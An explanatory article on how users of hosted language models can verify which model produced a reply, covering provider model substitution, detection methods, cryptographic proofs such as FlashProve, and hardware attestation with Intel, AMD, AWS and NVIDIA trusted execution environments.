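# Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof for language model inference

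## What a user of a hosted model cannot check

Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof are two ways to give the user of a hosted language model evidence about the computation behind a reply. A hosted model runs on someone else's computers. The user sends a prompt over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), and gets text back. Most people use large models this way, since few can afford the hardware to run one and many developers don't let others download their best models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a user cannot check that a reply came from the model the developer names, and that the quality of the reply is an unreliable guide to which model produced it.

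### One request

Suppose a doctor sends a patient's history to a hosted model and asks for a summary. The provider's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists of an architecture, which is the order of its mathematical operations, and weights, which are numbers produced by training. The operations combine the weights with the tokens. The largest models of mid-2025 had hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic.

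Inference means running a trained model on a prompt. In the first stage, prefill, the processor handles all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the second, decode, it produces the reply one token at a time, feeding each new token back in before computing the next, so a 500-token summary takes roughly 500 sequential passes through the model. Anyone who has the summary and the same weights can process all 500 tokens at once, as in prefill, so rechecking a reply can be much faster than generating it. Huitula's *State of Verifiable Inference & Future Directions* gives this difference as the reason some checks need little compute.

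A user also cannot check the precision of the model's weights. Providers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and quantisation cuts that to 8 or fewer, often by converting the weights to small integers. At 8 bits, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 70 gigabytes instead of 140, so it needs fewer processors and usually replies faster. The output changes slightly, which may matter for some uses.

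The doctor who reads the summary cannot check whether the provider ran the advertised weights at the advertised precision, or whether the reply arrived as the model produced it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that someone with access to the server could tamper with the stream of tokens. The result would still read like a competent reply. The doctor also cannot tell who else saw the patient's history, which the provider's engineers or an intruder on the machine could have read.

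### Model substitution

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines model substitution as a provider secretly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The substitute may be a smaller model of the same family, a quantised copy, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned (further trained) variant. The obvious motive is money, but a provider may also reroute requests to a less busy variant when demand is heavy, without intending to cheat anyone. A researcher who relies on the replies will still attribute them to the wrong model.

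The best-documented cases of suspected model substitution involve resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models without disclosing where they send the requests. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three in depth. Of 24 endpoints (a model as sold by one service), 45.83% failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen queries with those of known models. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model supports a finding of substitution but does not prove it, and that the three popular resellers they tested do not represent the other 14. These resellers are even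 less representative of established providers.

A user can sometimes detect a substitution from the text alone, but not when the swap is subtle. In earlier work, classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to tell four models from their 8-bit versions, with 10,000 training samples per version, and accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. Asking the model what it is does not help much, because the models named at most their family and developer, and a hidden instruction from the provider could make them give a false name. A provider can also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

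Mixing makes detection harder still. In Cai and colleagues' notation, the advertised model gives each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a probability P_spec(*y*|*x*), and the cheaper substitute gives it P_alt(*y*|*x*). A provider that sends a share *p* of requests to the real model produces the blend

P_mixed(*y*|*x*) = *p* · P_spec(*y*|*x*) + (1 − *p*) · P_alt(*y*|*x*),

and as *p* approaches 1 the blend becomes almost indistinguishable from the honest distribution. Honest providers muddy the comparison too. They choose their own sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into picking each token), add penalties for repetition, and insert default instructions, mostly without documenting any of it.

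*API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for these honest differences. It first adjusts for shifts that affect a whole batch of replies, then counts the individual replies that remain improbable under the claimed model. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by a substitute model, it had at least a 69% chance of flagging the endpoint in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, it detected nothing. Users of closed models can't use the method because it needs a copy of the claimed model's weights to score replies.

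A model's actions may identify it more readily than its text. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses to call in set situations, and distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in its evaluation. But a statistical audit of text or actions judges an endpoint from a sample of its behaviour, whereas the doctor wants to know about a single summary.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity means that the advertised weights, at the advertised precision, processed the user's actual prompt and that the reply came back unaltered. Confidentiality means that only the agreed parties saw the data. Integrity does not guarantee confidentiality, because a provider could run the right model and still read a patient's history in the prompt.

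Proof of which model ran and privacy for the prompt are separate guarantees. Suppose a provider attaches to every summary a valid mathematical proof of which model produced it, but also keeps every prompt in a log that its engineers can search. A doctor using the service can be sure of the model but has no privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting where the user encrypts the prompt under a scheme that lets the provider compute on it without reading it. The provider then learns nothing about the patient, but it can still run a cheaper model on the encrypted text, and the user needs some further check to notice.

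Schemes that compute on encrypted data remain far slower than ordinary inference, which works on readable data. Encryption protects the conversation history while it crosses the network and while it is stored on disk. During the calculation, however, Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the system needs full access to the prompt, the weights and the reply, and whoever controls the operating system can normally copy all of them. Confidential computing is meant to protect data at this stage. Model owners want this protection too, because a company that runs its model on rented machines exposes its weights to the machines' owner.

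### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. For the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Anyone who knows the correct hash of a 140-gigabyte file of weights can therefore check a copy by hashing it and comparing 32 bytes.

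A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer uses a secret private key to produce the signature and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. The person checking also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular party, and a certificate chain links several certificates. For example, a chipmaker might use its root key to certify an intermediate key, then use the intermediate key to certify the key inside one processor. The person checking has to accept only the root key in advance and can then verify each signature in the chain.

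A signature shows who signed a message but not whether the message is true. This limits the comparison in Mint's *What is FlashProve?* between Anthropic's proof system and the signatures that let a recipient verify who sent an email. A dishonest provider could put a valid signature on a reply from the wrong model. To rule that out, a proof system needs a commitment, which is a value much smaller than the weights that the model owner computes from them and publishes. The owner cannot later pass off different weights as the committed ones, and nobody can work out the weights from the commitment. Help Net Security reports that the commitment takes up 6.5 megabytes for the 400-billion-parameter model on which Anthropic tested FlashProve. The commitment doesn't show which model the weights belong to, so somebody still has to establish that they are the advertised model's.

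A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine it protects, whose contents the machine's owner and operating system should be unable to read or alter. The hardware isolates the TEE's memory and disables debugging features that would otherwise expose a running program. In remote attestation, the TEE sends a distant party a signed statement, called a quote, that describes its hardware and gives its measurement, a hash of the code and settings inside the TEE. The user follows the certificate chain to the chipmaker and compares the measurement with the value the approved software should produce.

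A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a language model, the statement is roughly that weights matching a published commitment produce a given reply to a given prompt. The provider (the prover) does the heavy computation needed to generate the proof, and the user (the verifier) runs a much lighter check without learning the weights.

### Who has to trust whom

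Several parties besides the user are involved in the doctor's request. The model owner trained the model and holds its weights, the cloud operator runs the machines, and the chipmaker designed the processors. These roles can overlap. A developer with its own data centres, for example, is both model owner and cloud operator. A reseller may also sit between the user and the other parties, and an outside auditor may have tested the model before release. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a workshop published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the auditor's interest is in knowing whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply.

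Some researchers and companies would rely on attested hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, promotes trusted execution environments and counts AI inference among their main uses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed their system around them, and Cai and colleagues present them as a possible path to provable integrity. The user trusts the chipmaker to have built the isolation correctly and kept its signing keys safe. The user also trusts whoever examined the measured code, which may be the model owner, an auditor, or the user if the code is public. The user should have to trust the cloud operator's staff much less.

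Other researchers would rely on mathematical proof. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and Qu, Sun and colleagues propose proofs in *zkGPT* as a safeguard against providers who quietly deploy smaller models. With this approach, the user doesn't have to trust the chipmaker or the cloud operator for integrity, but must trust the cryptography, the software that checks the proof, and whoever links the commitment to a named model. Any capable user can make that link if the weights are open. If they are closed, the model owner or an auditor who has seen them has to make it. Whoever runs the model in the ordinary way can still read the prompt, so the user still depends on them to keep it confidential. Anthropic has worked on both approaches, but for different problems. Its 2025 paper dealt mainly with the secrecy of prompts and weights,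 and its 2026 work with the origin of replies.

A third approach uses checks that require less computation, alone or in combination. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that users cannot rerun large models and that full proofs require too much work from the prover. Pal and colleagues instead hide a few tokens with known correct outputs inside an encrypted prompt. In February 2026 they put proofs at thousands of times slower than plain inference, but the gap has since narrowed, with Help Net Security reporting in November an overhead of about 72 times per GPU for FlashProve. Depending on the check, the user may have to trust an auditor, or another computer in a network of strangers, to rerun a sample of requests honestly on a genuine copy of the weights. Huitula also describes schemes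 that need at least one honest watcher to challenge a false result, and suggests that providers could back up randomly chosen requests with a hardware attestation or a full proof.

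## The case for hardware: how a processor isolates and vouches for a program

Supporters of attested hardware accept that inference needs a readable prompt and readable weights. They propose to keep both inside a trusted execution environment, where the model runs as an ordinary program. Cloud companies already use background checks and access audits to limit what their staff can see. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), whose employer, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing, call such controls administrative in *AMD SEV-SNP*, because an insider with enough privileges can still read the machine's memory, which the hardware is meant to prevent.

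The program loses little speed, because the processor still computes on unencrypted numbers. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Llama 2 models on Intel server processors with and without protection. On one processor, the slowdown was about 5% to 6% with Intel SGX and 6% to 11% with Intel TDX. The TDX figure rose to 12% to 24% across two processors, partly because the hardware has to encrypt all traffic between them. Schemes that compute on encrypted data can be up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation, by the paper's estimate.

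Customers can already rent virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP from Microsoft Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, and a web server can move into one without recompilation, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. The article reports AMD's own measurements of the slowdown, about 4% on a general processor benchmark and 2% on server-side Java. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) found a slowdown of less than 3% on an in-memory database. None of these tests involved a language model, so Chrapek and colleagues' figures are a better guide here. The German certification body gematik already requires trusted execution environments for electronic patient records, according to *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025).

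### How a processor keeps its owner out

A cloud server usually runs virtual machines for several customers at once. A program called the hypervisor, which the cloud operator controls, divides processor time and memory among them. On ordinary hardware, the hypervisor can read everything in the virtual machines' memory.

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all combine encrypted memory with access checks. Data stays readable inside the processor, and dedicated circuits encrypt it on its way to the memory chips outside, using a key that the host software cannot obtain. The access checks are meant to block or expose tampering that encryption alone would miss. The host still decides which piece of physical memory stands behind each address that a program uses, so without these checks it could replace current encrypted data with an older copy, which the program would decrypt without noticing.

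SGX, which Intel introduced in 2015, protects a region inside a single program, called an enclave. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes how the processor reserves part of the memory for enclaves and blocks all access to it from outside, even by the operating system. The operating system still loads the enclave's pages (blocks of 4 kilobytes) and can move them to ordinary memory when space runs short. To move them, it has to use special instructions that encrypt each page and later detect an altered or outdated copy. When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the enclave's working values inside the enclave and replaces them with dummy values before the operating system takes over.

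TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain. The TDX module, a program signed by Intel, manages the domain's private memory in place of the hypervisor. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that each 64-byte line of memory carries an extra bit that marks it as protected. If the hypervisor reads a marked line, it gets only zeros. It can write to the line, but doing so clears the bit. When the trust domain next reads the line, the processor detects the change and the TDX module shuts the domain down.

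SEV-SNP also protects a whole virtual machine but leaves the hypervisor in charge of assigning memory. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, creates a different encryption key for each virtual machine. The hardware also checks a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of physical memory and the address at which that machine should see it. Suppose a patient's history sits at address A, and the hypervisor tries to swap in a different physical page. To pass the ownership check, the hypervisor must first assign the new page to address A, and the hardware then marks the page as not yet accepted. Only the virtual machine can accept a page. When the virtual machine next reads address A, it gets an error. Since it had already accepted that address, the error can only mean that the host has switched the memory, and the virtual machine should stop.

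The host keeps considerable power under all three designs. It decides when the workload runs and how much memory it gets, and it can end the workload at any time, so none of the designs guarantees availability. It also carries the network and disk traffic, so the protected software must encrypt whatever it sends out. The host can observe when the workload runs and for how long, and some attacks infer secrets from timing or from parts of the processor that programs share. According to a presentation by AMD's Singh, SEV-SNP does not protect against several of these attacks, or against advanced physical attacks on a running machine.

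### One program or a whole virtual machine

The designs differ in how much software the user has to trust. Costan and Devadas give the example of a cloud service that processes confidential medical images. With SGX, only the code that decrypts the images, processes them and encrypts the results needs to be in the enclave. The code that receives and stores the encrypted uploads can stay outside, where a flaw in it would not expose the images. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the user has to trust everything in the virtual machine, including a full operating system and its background services.

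SGX's smaller boundary takes more work to set up. Developers originally had to split a program by hand into protected and unprotected parts. Chrapek and colleagues avoided this with Gramine, a thin layer that stands in for the operating system inside an enclave, but found that requests it doesn't fully support could slow a complex program considerably. They judged TDX much easier to use because it ran standard Linux and common AI software, but it required trusting more code, and running a virtual machine reduced speed by a further 2% to 5%. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, also describes TDX as the more practical way to move a complete service, including the model server. Memory size need not rule out SGX. According to the vendor enclaive, later versions can protect up to 1 terabyte, several times what a 70-billion-weight model needs.

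The customer's software depends on parts that only the manufacturer can supply. For TDX, these include the processor, the TDX module and the Intel enclaves that sign attestations. Intel publishes the module's source code, but Cheng and colleagues note that customers must still trust that the version Intel signed matches the published code. SEV-SNP relies on AMD's silicon and the Secure Processor's firmware.

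The customer's own code can also fail. If the operating system inside a virtual machine has a flaw that a malicious message can trigger, an attacker can get in over the network without changing the attestation. An enclave is less prone to such flaws, but Costan and Devadas found enough gaps in the original SGX's guarantees to conclude that a security-conscious developer could not rely on it.

### From loaded code to a signed quote

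A remote user relies on attestation to learn whether the operator has turned on the isolation and what is running inside. The three technologies follow much the same procedure but use different names.

| | Intel SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the initial contents | MRENCLAVE | MRTD | MEASUREMENT (launch measurement) |
| Registers for later measurements | None | RTMR 0 to 3 | None |
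| Space for the program's own data | Report data, 64 bytes | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes |
| Signer | Intel's Quoting Enclave | Intel's Quoting Enclave | AMD Secure Processor |

**Loading and hashing.** The untrusted host loads the initial code, and the trusted hardware or firmware hashes each page as it arrives. For SEV-SNP, Asad and colleagues describe a chain in which each new digest *D* includes the one before it. In outline,

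D_new = SHA-384(D_old, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions),

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 384-bit output. Changing one byte, loading the same page at another address or loading the pages in a different order gives a different final value. MRTD and MRENCLAVE likewise cover both the contents and their position. Once loading ends, nobody can change the measurement. The host has seen everything it loaded, so the initial code must not contain secrets.

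**Later measurements.** A virtual machine starts from a small piece of firmware, which then loads an operating system and applications. TDX provides four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) to record these later stages. Each starts at zero, and software can only extend it:

RTMR_new = SHA-384(RTMR_old ‖ value),

where ‖ joins two strings end to end. A program that loads late therefore cannot erase the record of what loaded before it. By convention RTMR 0 covers the firmware's settings, RTMR 1 the core of the operating system and its start-up options, and RTMR 2 the applications.

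SEV-SNP has no equivalent registers, and Eisoldt and colleagues warn that its launch measurement typically covers only the firmware. Operators can also cover the operating system's core files by putting hashes of them into the firmware before launch. The measurement does not cover files that the machine reads from disk later, which may include the model's weights, unless the measured software checks them.

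To check that the quote is fresh, the verifier (whoever checks the quote) sends a random number called a nonce. The protected program creates a key pair for encrypted communication. It chooses what data to put in the 64-byte field, and it can cover both the nonce and the public key by hashing them together and putting the result there.

**Signing.** On an AMD machine, the Secure Processor signs the report directly. On an Intel machine, the processor first produces a report with an authentication code that only the same machine can check. The Quoting Enclave, a small SGX enclave written by Intel, then checks the code and signs the report with its attestation key, producing a quote that anyone can verify. TDX reuses this mechanism, so a TDX host must also have SGX enabled, according to slides from Intel (2024).

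Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* describes the chain that ties the attestation key to a genuine Intel processor. Each processor contains a root provisioning key, and Intel keeps a copy. Another Intel enclave derives the provisioning certification key (PCK) from this root key and uses the PCK to certify the attestation key. Intel certifies the PCK through an intermediate certificate that leads to its root certificate. Intel's orientation guide explains that data centres can store these certificates locally, so that a verifier doesn't have to contact Intel for each quote.

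AMD's chain is shorter. The Secure Processor derives its signing key from secrets fused into the chip and from the versions of its firmware. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the signing key.

A genuine processor may run firmware with a known flaw. The quote therefore includes version numbers, and the verifier rejects versions below a chosen minimum and any key on the manufacturer's revocation list. On AMD processors, a firmware update changes the signing key, so old firmware cannot forge the new version's signatures. The verifier also checks that debugging is off.

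The last step is to compare the measurements with the expected values, because a processor will sign the hash of any program, including a malicious one. Whoever examined the approved code must also confirm that it produces the expected hash, which is easier if others can rebuild the software and get an identical file.

### A client sends a prompt

Suppose the doctor's summary service runs in a TDX trust domain and its developer has published the expected measurements. The doctor's software could proceed as follows.

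1. It generates a random nonce and sends it to the service.
2. The program in the trust domain creates a new key pair, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and requests a quote with this hash in REPORTDATA.
3. The service returns the quote and the public key. It can put both in the certificate that it presents when opening a connection under TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic.
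4. The client follows the signatures from the quote to Intel's root certificate, then checks the revocation lists and the patch level.
5. It compares MRTD and the RTMRs with the published values, hashes the public key and nonce itself, and confirms that the result matches REPORTDATA.
6. It completes the encrypted connection to that key and sends the patient's history.

The private key exists only inside the trust domain, so the host relays data it cannot read. The reply returns over the same connection, and nobody in between can alter it undetected. The client can send more prompts over the same connection without requesting a new quote each time.

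Leaving out the nonce allows a replay, which *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes as an attacker resending evidence from before the system was corrupted. If REPORTDATA still includes the public key, an old quote helps only someone who has obtained the matching private key, perhaps by breaking into the service later. That person could keep impersonating the service after its owner had shut down the compromised machine. With a nonce, the attacker would need a new quote, which the shut-down machine cannot supply.

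Leaving out the key is worse, because it allows a relay attack that needs no stolen secret. The operator runs one honest trust domain and one ordinary server that logs every prompt. The ordinary server passes the client's nonce to the trust domain, gets back a valid, fresh quote, and sends it to the client with the server's own public key. Every signature and measurement is correct, so the client encrypts the patient's history to the logging server's key. If REPORTDATA included a hash of the trust domain's key, the client would see that it didn't match the key it had received.

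A separate service often checks the attestation and passes on the result. Intel's slides list several possible hosts for this service, including the cloud provider, the application's vendor and an independent company. If the cloud provider hosts it, the user still has to trust the provider, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Releasing the key to encrypted weights

Attestation can also protect the model's owner. Suppose a company licenses its model to a hospital that will run it on the hospital's own machines. If the company hands over readable weights, the hospital can copy them. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes an alternative in which the company encrypts the weights before delivering them. The company gives the decryption key to a key server, or key broker, with a policy that specifies which software may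 receive the key.

When the hospital starts the model server inside a confidential virtual machine, the server sends an attestation to the key broker. The broker checks it much as the doctor's client did, and sends the key over an encrypted channel only if the hardware is genuine and the software matches the policy. The server then decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer prompts. If the hospital's staff start a different program, or the approved program with different settings, the broker withholds the key and they have only the encrypted files.

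This control can only distinguish between programs whose measurements differ. Confidential AI found that two applications in separate containers (packages of software that share an operating system) on the same virtual machine had identical attestations, because both started after the launch measurement was complete. Under a policy based on that measurement alone, either application could have obtained the other's secrets. The company therefore also had to identify each application separately and tie that identity to the attestation.

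NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* uses the same arrangement for models that run on GPUs, but warns that it does not protect against vulnerabilities in the application. An approved model server with a bug could still leak the weights after it receives the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report on the security of model weights. For models whose theft would be most dangerous, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where available, and calls for an audit to confirm that the code inside does not leak the weights.

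### When the cloud operator is the root of trust

AWS also offers its own system, Nitro, whose certificates lead to AWS instead of a chipmaker. A customer can run sensitive code in a Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine attached to the customer's ordinary one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list Nitro alongside SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP as hardware that isolates a workload. A developer at the blockchain company Ritual disputes that classification in a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, arguing that Nitro lacks memory encryption and the kind of hardware isolation that Intel and AMD provide.

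The same post praises Nitro's attestation for its simplicity. The verifier checks the measurements in one signed document, which has a single certificate chain to the AWS root. Only AWS can issue such a document, so it also shows that the enclave runs on AWS's infrastructure, whereas an Intel quote alone does not show whose building the processor is in.

Nitro suits a model owner who trusts AWS but wants to keep the weights from the customer's administrators or from an intruder on the customer's main virtual machine. It gives weaker evidence to a user who is worried about AWS itself. AWS designed Nitro to prevent access by its operators, promises this in its service terms and had a third party review the design. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such restrictions are hard for outsiders to verify themselves.

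Confidential virtual machines from Intel and AMD also require some trust in the cloud operator. Eisoldt and colleagues found that all the major providers keep control of critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervene in attestation. According to the Ritual developer, MRTD on Azure measures a layer of Microsoft's software beneath the customer's operating system. The developer concludes that users of all three large clouds end up trusting the operator. Still, Microsoft would have more difficulty hiding a change to that layer than AWS would have on Nitro. The change would give the TDX quote a different MRTD, under a signature that traces back to Intel, whereas AWS provides both the measurement and the signature on Nitro.

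## Extending the protected environment to GPUs and other accelerators

A confidential virtual machine protects data while it is in the CPU and the CPU's memory, but most large language models run on accelerators, which are chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU). A GPU has its own memory and firmware, and it exchanges data with the CPU over a connection called PCIe, which anyone who controls the machine can tap. If the doctor's summary service ran its model on an ordinary GPU, its TDX quote could pass every check even though the patient's history left the protected environment in readable form.

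### Why a GPU needs its own attestation

A confidential virtual machine can use disks and network cards without trusting them, because it encrypts the data it sends them and they never need to read it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* why this encryption is not enough for a GPU, which has to compute on readable data. The GPU therefore has to decrypt the data internally, and the virtual machine has to verify what device it is connected to before it shares a key.

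The CPU's quote alone cannot establish whether the GPU can be trusted, because the host decides which GPU to attach. The host could attach one with altered firmware, or reassign a GPU that still holds the previous customer's data in memory. On an ordinary GPU, the host's administrators can also read the memory directly over PCIe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify debugging tools as another risk, since a memory dump from the accelerator would bypass the CPU's protections.

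Academic researchers proposed protected GPUs, such as Graviton, before any were on sale. Graviton's designers could only emulate it because they could not modify NVIDIA's closed hardware. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial protected GPU, the Hopper-generation H100. Its protection works only alongside a confidential virtual machine, such as one built on TDX or SEV-SNP.

### NVIDIA's design, from power-on to the first prompt

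NVIDIA publishes overviews of its design but leaves many details undocumented. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the design by recording what NVIDIA's partly open-source software exchanged with an H100. They compared these records with NVIDIA's patents, a conference talk and an NVIDIA engineer's post on a developer forum.

NVIDIA gives each GPU its identity at the factory by fusing a unique private key into the chip. According to NVIDIA, the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate chain leads to NVIDIA's own root, so the user has to trust a second chipmaker.

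When the GPU starts, a small security processor boots first and checks the firmware for a second processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. NVIDIA's driver, a program inside the confidential virtual machine, supplies this firmware through unprotected memory. The host could alter it there, so the GPU runs it only if it has a valid NVIDIA signature. An old version with a known flaw can still have a valid signature, so the GPU also measures the firmware and combines the measurements with its fused secret to derive an attestation key. The fused identity key certifies the attestation key. This certification ties each signed report to one physical GPU and the firmware it started.

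The driver and the managing processor then open a session under SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The two establish a master secret and derive the working keys from it. Gu and colleagues count 44 working keys on an H100. Most belong to the GPU's eight copy engines, which move large blocks of data, and each engine has separate keys for incoming and outgoing data.

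The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, and the virtual machine cannot write directly to the GPU's protected memory. They exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can also read. To send a prompt, software in the virtual machine encrypts it with a session key and places it in the buffer. A copy engine fetches it, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into the GPU's protected memory. The reply returns the same way, encrypted with a different key. Both sides count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so the check fails if the host puts an old message back in the buffer. The host should see only encrypted content, though Gu and colleagues found that some of the control information around it was readable.

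A hardware filter on the PCIe connection blocks the host from accessing the protected memory and most of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings. To test the filter, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole register space of an H100 in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned such a value. NVIDIA has not published what these registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why the registers need to stay visible.

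Before the service uses the GPU, a verifier program in the virtual machine sends it a nonce and asks for an attestation report. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root, using its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then checks the signature on the report, which can hold up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings. The verifier compares these measurements with the expected values, which NVIDIA publishes in signed files for each version of the driver and firmware. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. The match shows that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA approved, but it does not cover the model's weights, which the service loads afterwards.

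At the end, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the host can attach it to another virtual machine.

### What the researchers had to infer

It is unclear which part of the GPU handles attestation. NVIDIA assigned it to the security processor that boots first in its talk, but to another engine, called SEC2, in its patents. Gu and colleagues could not see inside the GPU to check. They consider the difference unimportant for security because the user has to trust both parts. The order in which the processors start is also less certain, since it comes from the forum post and its last step is hidden in the hardware.

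The more important gap in the evidence concerns CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which a model server loads weights and prompts onto the GPU. Because the relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source, Gu and colleagues could watch it collect session keys and call standard encryption functions but could not follow the data itself. They therefore describe the encrypted route for weights and prompts as reasoned speculation. They did observe encryption directly for transfers that the open-source driver handles.

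### Readable data in GPU memory

The H100 does not encrypt its memory while a model is running. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, reports that the design protects this memory with access controls alone. About 90% of the memory can form the protected region, and the filter blocks the host from accessing that region.

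CPUs encrypt their memory because it usually sits on separate modules, where an attacker can reach the wiring. The H100's memory is in the same sealed package as the processor. To read it directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe dense internal connections without destroying the chip. NVIDIA's threat model, its list of the attacks the design should withstand, excludes this attack as impractical.

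That assumption may be reasonable for the doctor, who mainly worries about a curious engineer or a network intruder, but it is harder to accept for the owner of a very valuable model. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires protection against physical attacks for the models whose theft would be most dangerous, and its potential thieves include the most capable states. NVIDIA's design makes such an attack difficult, but anyone who did get a probe onto those connections would find the weights unencrypted.

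### From one GPU to eight

Large models often do not fit on one GPU. At 8 bits per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up about 400 gigabytes, and the H100s that Gu and colleagues tested had 80 gigabytes of memory each. The service has to split such a model across several GPUs, which pass intermediate results to one another while they compute each token. NVIDIA's servers carry this traffic over fast links, called NVLink, and the switches that connect them.

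NVIDIA's first software for Hopper allowed only one protected GPU per virtual machine. A later release added Protected PCIe, a mode that lets one virtual machine use several. But Gu and colleagues, citing a presentation by NVIDIA, report that this mode encrypts only PCIe traffic, leaving NVLink traffic unencrypted to preserve speed. Someone who could tap the links or switches might therefore read or change the intermediate results, even if every GPU had passed attestation.

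Blackwell, the next generation, adds encryption to NVLink. NVIDIA states that this lets its HGX B200 and B300 systems protect up to eight GPUs together. It tested a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on a B300 system and measured a slowdown of about 8% at most. Its account does not cover rack-scale systems, which connect many more GPUs over NVLink, so a customer whose model needs a whole rack can't assume from it that the protection extends that far.

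Blackwell's designers also planned to eliminate the staging buffer. Under an arrangement called Trusted I/O, the virtual machine first checks the GPU's identity and settings, then lets it read and write private memory directly. The hardware at each end of the PCIe connection encrypts the traffic, so software would no longer have to encrypt every transfer, and developers would have fewer chances to leave something unprotected by mistake. The CPU must also support Trusted I/O, and Intel and AMD have each designed an extension for it. However, in early 2026, Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and Linux had only just gained its first code to support Trusted I/O.

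Google Cloud already offers virtual machines that pair AMD's SEV with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and encrypt the data travelling between the CPU and GPU.

### Checking the CPU and GPU together

Users need evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU's report and the measurements from TDX or SEV-SNP against reference values. A key broker can then release the key that decrypts the model weights. NVIDIA says this check typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual replies.

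*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes a system that combines the two checks and adds a third. As the confidential virtual machine starts, the hardware measures its firmware, and the measurements extend to the operating system and a small attestation module inside it. The module asks the GPU driver to attest the GPU. The virtual machine then submits both reports to a separate attestation service, which runs in its own trusted execution environment. If the reports satisfy the user's policy, the service gives the module a signing key. The module hashes the running AI application and signs the hash. The service releases the keys to the data only after this step.

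Schambach and colleagues added the third check because an insider can still have access even when both reports are good. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a program whose administrators can open a command line inside a running virtual machine, even a confidential one. ENCLAVEX gives secrets only to the approved application and disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory.

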